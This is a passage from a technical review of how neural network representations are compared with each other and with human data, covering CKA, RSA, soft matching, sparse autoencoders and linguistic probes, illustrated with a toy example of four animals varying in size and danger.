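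Gröger and colleagues used this correction to re-examine the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score based on whether two models give an input the same ten nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. A neighbour score ignores almost everything about distance, so it supports a narrower claim than CKA was meant to support.

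The number of inputs needed for a stable CKA value depends on the version of CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions settled at about ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but one that gives most weight to very close neighbours needed more.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Larger samples don't help if the inputs make different systems look alike. Suppose a researcher tests a network on a mouse, a tiger and a dog, and people place the dog at (0, 0), halfway between the others. In this set, larger animals are always more dangerous. A network that represents only size therefore has perfect CKA and RSA scores with the human table. If the researcher replaces the dog with the wasp and the cow, the network's CKA falls to 0.71.

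Dujmović and colleagues call the first result a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect. They produced both in image classifiers by adding a single coloured pixel to every training image, at a position that revealed the category. The network learned to rely on the pixel and performed at chance without it. In one arrangement, categories that were close together in a normally trained network also had pixels that were close together. The RSA score between this network and a normal one, on images with the pixel, was then about as high as between two normal networks. With other arrangements it was much lower.

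They then repeated the experiment with brain data. Networks that relied on a small coloured patch matched activity in the visual cortex of macaques as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. To match human brain data, they only had to arrange the pixels by a simple hierarchy, with animate categories near one another and inanimate ones elsewhere, rather than copy the brain's distances. Real categories have many features that follow such a hierarchy, including colour and texture, which makes accidental agreement plausible. But the researchers built these confounds themselves and acknowledge that they can't tell whether similar ones explain existing results.

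One could define two systems as having the same representation if their distances match, which is consistent for claims limited to the tested inputs. But this definition doesn't support the claim that a network recognises danger when it may only be recognising size. The modulation effect also means that the distances may stop matching on the next set of inputs.

Some of the shared structure is measurable. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, start from the observation that similar images tend to have similar activations in early layers, even in a random network. If $K$ is a network's table of similarities and $K_0$ is the table for the raw images, they replace $K$ with

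$$K - \hat\alpha K_0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the number that makes the remaining table as small as possible. They then calculate CKA or RSA from what is left. Both corrected scores still ignore rotations and isotropic scaling.

In a small demonstration, they compared the first layers of two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise, and then of a trained network and a version of it retrained on other images:

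| Networks | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two scrambled with noise | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| One trained, one retrained | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Ordinary CKA rated the scrambled pair as more alike, and the correction reversed this. The same effect probably explains why Davari and colleagues also found high CKA between the early layers of a normal network, an untrained one and one trained on random labels.

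In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked whether pairs of trained networks scored clearly higher than pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 trained pairs did so with corrected CKA, while either none or 14 did with ordinary CKA, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, at most a few did with either version. The trained networks had learned from different images and labels, so their later layers may really have differed.

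The correction has limits in comparisons with people. It removes only the part of the table that is proportional to the similarity of the raw images. A single coloured pixel barely affects that similarity, so the correction would probably miss the confounds that Dujmović and colleagues built. It can also remove real agreement, such as when people and a network both group ripe tomatoes with red peppers because of their colour. The raw images share that pattern, but it is still part of how people compare them.

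Debiasing and shuffling don't solve this problem either. Shuffling breaks the link between each input and its activations, so any similarity that comes from the inputs counts as better than chance. A more direct approach is to measure a suspected confound and compare its contribution with that of the intended feature. Larger numbers usually have more digits, so Cacioli checked whether digit count could explain the logarithmic distances. Magnitude accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in distances and digit count for 8% to 15%. This works only for confounds that researchers have thought of. If they can choose the inputs, they can also pick ones that separate the features, as the wasp and the cow separate size from danger.

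## Rotation and the meaning of single axes

CCA, CKA, Procrustes analysis, and RSA with Euclidean or cosine distances all give the same score when a representation is rotated or reflected, though either change can alter what a unit responds to. With inputs that separate size from danger, these measures can therefore show whether a network distinguishes the two, but not which of its units, if any, responds to danger.

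### A turned square and a flipped axis

Suppose a network represents the four animals exactly as people do, with one unit for size and one for danger. We can rotate its activations by 45 degrees, or leave size alone and reverse the sign of danger:

| Animal | Original | Rotated by 45° | Danger flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (−1, 1) |
| Wasp | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −1) |
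| Cow | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Tiger | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (1, −1) |

Both changes preserve every distance and angle, so CKA and CCA with the human table stay at 1. But after the rotation, the first unit is proportional to size minus danger and the second to size plus danger. Each unit now has a correlation of 0.71, in absolute value, with both size and danger, so neither unit represents danger alone.

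After the flip, each unit still tracks one concept, but the danger unit's sign is reversed. A later step might label an animal dangerous whenever the second unit is above zero. That rule is right about all four animals before the flip, but afterwards it labels the wasp and the tiger harmless and the mouse and the cow dangerous.

The sign of an axis is a convention as long as whatever reads the axis changes along with it. Anders Celsius's own thermometer put water's boiling point at 0 and its freezing point at 100, and it recorded the same temperatures. If we flip an axis and also flip the signs of the network's next weights that read it, every output stays the same. A probe newly trained on the flipped axis learns the opposite weight.

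The sign of an axis is no longer just a convention when something depends on it in a fixed way. A ReLU unit does, because it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. So does a probe trained on one version of a network and reused on the next, or an alarm that goes off when a unit's activation exceeds a threshold. Steering also depends on the sign, because researchers add a fixed direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and a flipped axis would push the model the wrong way. A score that ignores flips has excess invariance for claims about any of these, but not for claims about what a new probe could learn.

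The right invariances also depend on the human data. Similarity judgments don't identify axes, so a measure that compares a model with them can ignore both rotations and flips. It shouldn't ignore either when the human data are ratings. Reversing a danger rating, for example, swaps "more dangerous" and "less dangerous".

### Why a network might favour its own axes

Whether rotating the network's representation is harmless depends on whether its single units have a special role. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a layer's basis, its set of unit axes, privileged if something makes features tend to line up with single units. Nothing does this in word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers. Researchers who want a gender direction there have to construct one, for example by subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man".

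The clearest incentive is a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. Applying ReLU to the original animals gives (0, 0) for the mouse, (0, 1) for the wasp, (1, 0) for the cow and (1, 1) for the tiger, which are still four different points. Applying it to the rotated animals gives (0, 0) for both the mouse and the wasp, so no later layer can tell them apart. A rotation after the ReLU would do no harm, because the next weight matrix could reverse it. *Soft Matching Distance* makes this objection to the usual defence of rotation-invariant scores, which accounts for the weight matrix but not the nonlinearity.

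*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) examines which transformations of a representation leave the network's accuracy unchanged and whether any basis would work equally well. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests whether the activations themselves cluster around the directions that a nonlinearity singles out.

A transformer's residual stream has no unit-wise nonlinearity, and with RMSNorm the surrounding weights can absorb any rotation. Training may still favour its axes, because common methods such as Adam scale each weight's update separately. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, suggest one way this could happen. Each transformer block contains nonlinear units that add their output to the stream. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few of these units, it may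 come to respond to the same things as they do.

*Contravariance Theory* offers a more general explanation, attributing privileged axes to the constraints of a hard task. As de Varda and colleagues point out, the paper's result for single units relies on unit-wise nonlinearities, so it does not predict privileged axes in the residual stream.

### The soft matching distance

The soft matching distance can test for privileged axes, because it reacts to rotation but not to the order of the units. It works by pairing up units. Write $c_i$ for column $i$ of $X$, which has $p$ units, and $e_j$ for column $j$ of $Y$, which has $q$. Then

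$$d(X, Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\lVert c_i - e_j \rVert^2}.$$

The entries of $P$ are nonnegative, each row sums to $1/p$, and each column sums to $1/q$. We can think of the units of $X$ as warehouses with equal stocks and the units of $Y$ as shops with equal orders, where $P_{ij}$ is the amount that warehouse $i$ sends to shop $j$. Shipping costs more when the two units respond more differently. If $p = q$, the cheapest plan pairs the units one to one. If $p < q$, some warehouses have to split their stock between shops, and if $p > q$, some shops have to combine deliveries from several warehouses.

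Between layers of equal width, the distance ignores only relabelling of the units. It also stays the same if someone duplicates every unit, since each copy then carries half the stock. A version of the score replaces the squared distances with correlations $r_{ij}$ and maximises their weighted sum:

$$s(X, Y) = \max_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}.$$

This version also ignores shifts and a separate positive scale for each unit. Apart from the shifts, the changes it ignores are those that the weights around ReLU units can absorb. For the four animals, the score with the human table is 1 in the original coordinates and 0.71 after the rotation. After the flip it is 0, because the correlation of −1 for danger cancels the correlation of 1 for size, and pairing the units the other way round also gives 0. A researcher who regards signs as conventions can use absolute correlations instead, which make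 the flipped score 1 again.

A simpler method matches each unit of one network to its best partner in the other and allows several units to share a partner. As a result, wide layers look similar to almost everything. *Soft Matching Distance* illustrates this with two networks that have nothing in common and a third that contains the units of both. The simpler method gives each of the first two networks a score of 1 with the third, while soft matching gives 0.5.

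Soft matching can be too strict for comparisons with people. If a layer has 768 units, one of them a perfect match for size, another a perfect match for danger and the rest unrelated to either, its score with the two human columns is only $2/768 \approx 0.003$. That low score is sensible when testing whether the layer consists of these two concepts. To test whether each concept has its own unit, it is better to look for the best unit for each concept. The researcher should then check the match on new inputs, because some units in a wide layer may correlate with a concept by chance.

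### Evidence from brains and networks

The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, contains 64 filters, many of which detect edges. *Soft Matching Distance* shows that few signs of edge detection remain in single filters after a random rotation, although CKA and CCA treat the original and rotated versions as equivalent before the nonlinearity. The paper also compares deeper layers of two networks while gradually rotating one network's representation. The score was highest in the original axes and fell as the rotation increased, even when the networks had different architectures or training images.

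Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found axes that are consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. They also report advantages of these axes, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

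Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes help with the task. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference classified images more accurately than those pushed away, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes work better than others, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the axes, because soft matching is also sensitive to the distances between inputs. Pushing a network away from a good reference could therefore damage more than its axes.

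*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports contrary evidence. Most of the dimensions people share appear only after a separate rotation for each person, and only about the first ten appear in the same places across brains. However, that comparison paired points in different brains by anatomical position, perhaps imprecisely. Soft matching pairs units by their responses, regardless of location, so it could match similarly tuned points that are in different places in two brains.

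De Varda and colleagues compared twelve language models from six families with other models, brain scans of people reading sentences, linguistic features, and human word ratings. They matched each target to its most correlated unit on one set of inputs, then measured the correlation on another set.

| Target | Correlation, original axes | Correlation, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
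| Brain responses, first set of 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, second set of 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes scored higher for all twelve models in each of these comparisons. They also scored higher for eleven of the twelve on ratings of how strongly people associate 13,372 words with each sense, by 0.054 on average, and for nine on ratings of emotional qualities such as pleasantness, by 0.032. In a separate set of models, the advantage was close to zero before training and about 0.014 by the end, so most of it must come from training.

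But the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find beat the original axes for every model and every target, mostly by a wide margin. They call the axes "partially canonical". The gaps in the table are small, so a rotation-invariant score for the residual stream misses a real pattern, but probably not a large one. Khosla and colleagues found that the original axes were much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory brain regions. De Varda and colleagues also matched units by absolute correlation, so their results don't show whether signs recur.

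Sensitivity to axes can change which networks seem to resemble the brain. *Soft Matching Distance* compared four image classifiers with three visual pathways. Linear regression ranked the classifiers similarly for all three, whereas soft matching favoured convolutional networks over transformers for the pathway that supports object recognition. Many neuroscientists would expect this result, which is encouraging but makes it an imperfect test. Wu and colleagues measured how well each score separates families of vision models by dividing the gap between average within-family and between-family similarity by the spread. Soft matching reached 3.59, lower than RSA at 3.95 and linear CKA at 3.91, neither of which uses information about single units.

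### Concepts that lie along no single unit

A linear readout loses nothing when its inputs rotate. If it reads danger with weights $w$, then after a rotation $Q$ it can use $Q^{\top}w$:

$$(XQ)(Q^{\top}w) = Xw.$$

The rotated weights have the same length as the original ones, so even a penalty on the sum of squared weights is unchanged. On this view, a concept is a direction, which lines up with a single unit only by chance.

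Rotation can affect a readout that is limited to a few units. For the original animals, the danger readout has weights (0, 1), whose absolute values add up to 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the weights are (−0.71, 0.71), so the readout uses both units and the absolute values add up to 1.41. De Varda and colleagues found that readouts of linguistic features and word ratings concentrated their weight on fewer units in the original axes than after random rotations. They suggest that this concentration limits interference between features, but they did not test that.

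Some sets of concepts cannot line up with units under any rotation. If a layer with two units represents three concepts by directions 120 degrees apart, at most one of them can lie along an axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies layers like this, which represent more features than they have units, and stresses that features often fail to align with units even in a privileged basis. A unit in such a layer responds to several unrelated things. It may still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would, which is enough to make the axes privileged. But a low score for the best single unit is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

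### Sparse autoencoders as a source of new axes

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to talk about single axes without relying on the network's own units. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of features $f(x)$, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up one direction per active feature to produce a reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x)),$$

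where $S$ penalises codes that are not sparse. If all the activations rotate, the encoder and decoder can rotate with them, leaving both the features and the error unchanged. Matching these features to human concepts can therefore ignore the arbitrary axes of a layer and still support claims about individual features. Stretching some directions more than others does change the error, and so may change the features.

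The new axes would settle which axes a measure should use if they were the only possible ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of features as unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one trained on the same layer. Some of these features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others overlapped with features the smaller autoencoder already had, and increased the error unless they replaced those features.

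However, a larger autoencoder can learn different features without capturing more information. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six features and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution because fewer features are active at once.

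Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They recommend choosing the number of features to suit the task and leave open whether canonical features exist. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports further problems, with features that are redundant or respond to several things.

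In the four-animal example, if an autoencoder finds one feature for "large" and one for "dangerous", the best F1 score for danger is 1. If a bigger autoencoder finds a feature for each animal, the best single feature for danger is on for only one of the two dangerous animals. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so F1 falls to 0.67 even though the network hasn't changed. A claim about one feature is therefore a claim about both the layer and a particular autoencoder, unless the researcher shows that it holds for other autoencoders too.

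### Translation and concept consistency

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to ask whether two networks share concepts, which can mean two different things. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate them. Let $x$ and $y$ be the activations of two networks for the same input, with encoders $E_1$ and $E_2$ and decoders $D_1$ and $D_2$. Translation means that the code from one network produces the activations of the other:

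$$D_2(E_1(x)) = y.$$

Concept consistency means that the codes themselves match, feature by feature:

$$E_1(x) = E_2(y).$$

The two are equivalent if each autoencoder reconstructs its own network perfectly and no decoder gives the same output for two different codes. If the codes match, then $D_2(E_1(x)) = D_2(E_2(y)) = y$, so translation works. Conversely, if translation works, $D_2$ maps both $E_1(x)$ and $E_2(y)$ to $y$, so by the second condition they must be equal.

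In linear models, both goals lead to CCA. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be linear codes with $k$ centred, uncorrelated columns of variance 1. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert Z_1 - Z_2 \rVert^2 = 2k - 2\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the correlation between column $j$ of one code and column $j$ of the other. Making the codes as similar as possible therefore means maximising the sum of these correlations, as CCA does. Training for translation alone determines only the combined effect of an encoder and the other network's decoder. When each network must also reconstruct itself, with the same constraint on the codes, the encoders again come from CCA.

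In the linear case, the axes of two networks' codes can match without corresponding to any concept, because rotating both codes in the same way doesn't change how much they differ.

Sparse autoencoders violate the second condition for equivalence. They have more features than the layer has units, so many codes can produce the same activations. Suppose danger is feature 5 in the first network's autoencoder and feature 9 in the second's. Each decoder can learn to produce danger from either feature. Translation then works perfectly, but the codes never match. Sparsity might prevent this mismatch, so Dhimoila and colleagues tested whether it does.

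Their benchmark, InterVenchA, checks whether work done on one network carries over to another. For example, it trains a probe that uses only a few features of the first network. To test concept consistency, it applies the same weights to the same-numbered features of the second network. To test translation, it uses those weights to combine the second network's decoder directions into a probe for its raw activations. Other parts remove the features linked to a category and check whether the same removal works in the other network. These are the results for three image models, with separate averages for translation and consistency:

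| What training encouraged, besides reconstruction | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Both, with matched images for 1 in 100 and similar overall distributions | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Pursuing each goal mainly improved that goal's own score, so the equivalence does not hold in practice. Even if one network's features can reconstruct another's activations, the two networks may not have the same features.

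Matching only the overall distributions of activations or codes never produced concept consistency. In the square of four animals, flipping danger swaps the mouse with the wasp and the cow with the tiger but leaves the set of four points unchanged, so matching distributions can't detect the flip. Two known pairs, mouse with mouse and wasp with wasp, would rule out every such rearrangement. In the experiment, too, a small share of matched images was enough to produce concept consistency.

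Translating to the other network and back is no better as a check, because if both translations flip the danger axis, every animal ends up where it started. An autoencoder that Dhimoila and colleagues trained on such round trips scored 0.072 for translation and 0.000 for consistency.

The design of a method can also create agreement. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for several networks that adds their separate codes into one shared code. The crosscoder scored 0.794 for consistency with the shared code, but 0.000 when each network had to produce its own code.

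Dhimoila et al. tested whether the benchmark matches human judgments by recruiting eight colleagues and relatives, who completed 2,063 trials. In each trial, a participant saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one network, then chose which of two other sets of images was more similar to them. One set came from the same-numbered feature in the second network and the other from a random feature.

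| Features | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Control: no training for agreement | 51.7% |
| Trained for agreement, but the probe failed to transfer | 58.6% |
| Trained for agreement, and the probe transferred | 66.5% |

After allowing for differences between participants and between features, the odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for features with successful transfer as for those with failed transfer (95% interval 1.24 to 1.81), and 2.75 times as high as for the control features (95% interval 2.27 to 3.34).

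The benchmark therefore measures something people can see. The agreement is modest, because participants still preferred the random feature in a third of the trials where the probe had transferred. The comparison also used extreme cases, with transfer accuracy above 0.9 or below 0.2, so it doesn't show that smaller differences in the score correspond to anything people can see. It also tested only the benchmark's probe results.

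### A score designed to react to rotation

Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, treats sensitivity to rotation as the purpose of a score called Shesha, which describes a single representation. Each calculation splits the units at random into two halves, builds a table of cosine distances from each half, and finds the rank correlation between the two tables. The score is the average correlation over many splits, usually 30. A high value means that either half of the units recovers much the same order of distances.

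Reordering the units or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change Shesha, but a rotation can, because it can spread information over more units or concentrate it in fewer. In one demonstration, Raju rotated a representation so that its units lined up with its main directions of variation. Shesha fell from 0.903 to nearly zero, while linear CKA between the original and rotated versions was 1.000.

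High stability does not mean that single axes are meaningful. With one unit for size and one for danger, the four animals have a stability of −0.5, because the size unit groups the mouse with the wasp and the danger unit groups it with the cow. The score is higher when units are redundant, and a network with exactly one unit per concept has no redundancy.

A representation can have low stability and still be good. Among 170 vision models, DINOv2 was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six datasets, yet it performed well on new tasks. Raju recommends using the score more narrowly, to warn researchers who analyse only some of a layer's units that their results may depend on which units they choose. On five of the six datasets, probes trained on random subsets of units varied less in models with higher stability, after controlling for how well the representation suited the task. How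 well it suited the task predicted this variation more consistently than stability did.

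## Probes and fitted maps

A probe predicts a concept from a layer's activations and is scored on how well it does so. Unlike CCA or CKA, it usually tests one concept at a time, so it can show which concept a network lacks. The maps that the researcher lets the probe fit determine the score's invariances.

### What a fitted map can undo

Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of allowed maps and $q$ for how well a prediction matches the human data. The probe's score is the best that any allowed map achieves:

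$$s(X, Y) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} q(f(X), Y).$$

A fitted score is invariant to an invertible transformation $T$ of the activations if, for every allowed map $f$, the maps $f \circ T$ and $f \circ T^{-1}$ are also allowed. Applying $f \circ T$ to $X$ gives the same output as applying $f$ to $T(X)$, so the best score on $X$ is at least as high as the best score on $T(X)$. Applying $f \circ T^{-1}$ to $T(X)$ gives the same output as applying $f$ to $X$, so the best score on $T(X)$ is also at least as high as the best score on $X$. The two best scores are therefore equal.

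An unpenalised linear probe predicts $Xw + c$. It can absorb any invertible matrix $A$ and any shift $b$ by changing its weights to $A^{-1}w$ and its constant to $c - b^{\top}A^{-1}w$:

$$(XA + \mathbf{1}b^{\top})A^{-1}w + c - b^{\top}A^{-1}w = Xw + c.$$

A penalty on the weights makes a probe sensitive to some linear transformations of the activations. If the activations $X$ become $XA$, with $A$ invertible, the weights $w$ must become $A^{-1}w$ to give the same predictions. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the prediction error, and this penalty stays the same for every $w$ only if $A$ is orthogonal. The probe is then invariant to rotations, reflections and shifts (if the constant carries no penalty), but not to stretching. With a fixed $\lambda$ it isn't even invariant to isotropic scaling, because doubling the activations halves the weights it needs. Tuning $\lambda$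 over a wide range largely removes this sensitivity to isotropic scaling.

If the probe can be any function, it can undo any one-to-one map of the activations, so its score depends only on how much information the activations contain. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information, the standard measure of this kind, as a way to compare layers because it is the same for any two layers in a network whose layers are all invertible.

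| Probe | Changes to the activations that it can absorb |
|---|---|
| Linear, penalty on the sum of absolute weights | Shifts, reordering units and flipping their signs |
| Linear, ridge penalty | Shifts, rotations and reflections |
| Linear, no penalty | Shifts and every invertible linear transformation |
| Small neural network, no penalty | At least the same as the unpenalised linear probe |
| Any function | Every one-to-one map |

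A small probe can be as invariant as a large one. A neural network probe first multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, which can absorb any invertible linear transformation whether the probe has ten hidden units or a thousand. Penalising large weights makes the score sensitive to the length of an axis, whereas cutting the hidden units only limits what the probe can compute.

The argument also applies to scores on held-out inputs, as long as the training data determine the map's predictions. But when a layer has more units than there are training inputs, many linear maps fit equally well. Software often returns the one with the smallest weights, which makes the score sensitive to stretching again.

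Allowing more maps can raise the best achievable score but never lower it. Almudévar and Ortega proved this for nested classes of maps and checked it on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. General linear maps with shifts always reconstructed one layer from another at least as well as rotations with scaling, which always did at least as well as rotations alone. CKA and RSA involve no explicit fitting, but in the fully connected networks they closely followed the score for rotations with scaling ($R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.91).

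### A short axis and a missing one

Linear CKA barely distinguished a network with a tenfold shorter danger axis from one with no danger axis. For a danger axis of relative length $k$, a ridge probe trained on the four animals predicts

$$\frac{4k^2}{4k^2 + \lambda} \times \text{danger}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the share of the variance in danger that each probe explains is:

| Danger axis in the network | Linear, no penalty | Linear, ridge | Any function |
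|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Shrunk tenfold | 1 | 0.075 | 1 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three probes detect the deletion, but only the ridge probe detects the shrinkage, and only if the researcher reports explained variance. Its predictions for the shrunken axis are tiny but have the right signs, so its classification accuracy would still be 100%. The ridge probe also becomes less sensitive to the shrinkage with more data. With a thousand photographs of each animal and the same $\lambda$, it explains 99.9% of the variance from the shrunken axis.

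A nonlinear probe can succeed where every linear probe fails. For example, a network might have one unit for size and another for the third pattern from the CCA examples (1 for mouse and tiger, −1 for wasp and cow). The product of the two units equals danger, so a probe that can multiply them explains all of the variance in danger, while a linear probe explains none. Whether this network "represents danger" therefore depends on whether the researcher allows multiplication. In 2019 and 2020, linguists and computer scientists argued over what a probe should be allowed to do.

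### Control tasks

Probes could identify words' parts of speech from a language model's activations with about 97% accuracy, but a powerful probe might have learned to do this itself from the training labels. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

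They used ELMo, a language model whose upper layers represent each word in the context of its sentence. On its first such layer, two probes that looked equally good had very different selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

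Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that this may explain its higher accuracy.

The method amounts to choosing a class of maps that can recover grammar but can't fit arbitrary labels. It needs many more categories than the toy example has. There are 16 ways to label four animals "yes" or "no". A linear probe on the square can fit 14 of them perfectly and get three animals right in the other two. Its average accuracy on random labels is 96.9%, so its selectivity for danger is only about 3 points. A probe that can fit every function has a selectivity of zero.

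Selectivity has the same invariances as the probe scores it is computed from, because the difference between two invariant scores is also invariant. An unpenalised linear probe has the same selectivity for the shrunken danger axis as for the original one.

Performance on random labels also depends on the representation, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective even though other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's possible explanation is that the representation helps with the control task. Random tags depend only on which word is present, and language models represent word identity very well.

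Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses them to test probes that predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. A control that tests a specific alternative explanation is more informative than generic random labels, though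 it rules out only that explanation.

### Every map for free

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea of restraining probes. They took the purpose of probing to be an estimate of the mutual information between a tag $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T; R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the representation is known. A probe's average prediction error, in bits, is at least $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the tag, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, it makes no difference whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe learned it.

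They also objected to control tasks directly. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

A theorem by Pimentel and colleagues shows the problem with allowing every map without penalty. BERT, an early transformer language model, almost certainly gives different sentences different activations. Because a one-to-one map loses no information, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentences do. The same would hold for almost any network that gave different sentences different activations, including an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe reveals facts about language but none about the representation.

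They instead measured BERT's advantage over fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, an advantage of 4.4% of the total. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, it did better in all eleven, by at most about 12%.

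In theory, BERT's advantage can never be negative, because its activations also identify the word, but in Turkish it was −4.2%. Finite data had made some of BERT's information harder to extract, so even in this experiment the results depended on how easily a probe could learn from the activations. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that researchers rigorously define ease of extraction.

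### Every map at a price

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had made a proposal of that kind a month earlier. It allows a complicated probe but penalizes its complexity. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to convey it.

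One way to handle this, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j),$$

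where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and $m$ is the number of blocks. A probe that learns quickly from few examples gives a short code. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly and charges more for those that must be precise.

They repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. Without a probe, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

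| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word without its context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, accuracy was higher for random tags than for real ones, but the code for random tags was nearly twice as long. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for random tags in eight, but their code was never shorter. The variational code also simplified the probes automatically, leaving 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones. In another experiment, an untrained version of ELMo's upper layers reached 95.7% accuracy, not far below the trained model's 97.8%, but its online code was 294 kilobits, compared with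 192 for the trained model.

Description length suits the shrunken danger axis better than either extreme, although its result depends on the amount of data. Suppose a code assumes that weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Sending a weight of 10 instead of 1 then takes about 71 more bits, but saves about 3 because the larger weight needs less precision. The extra 68 bits for a short axis are sent only once, however many inputs there are. They are a large addition for four danger labels, which take only 4 bits to send directly, but negligible for the hundreds of thousands of labels in the ELMo experiment.

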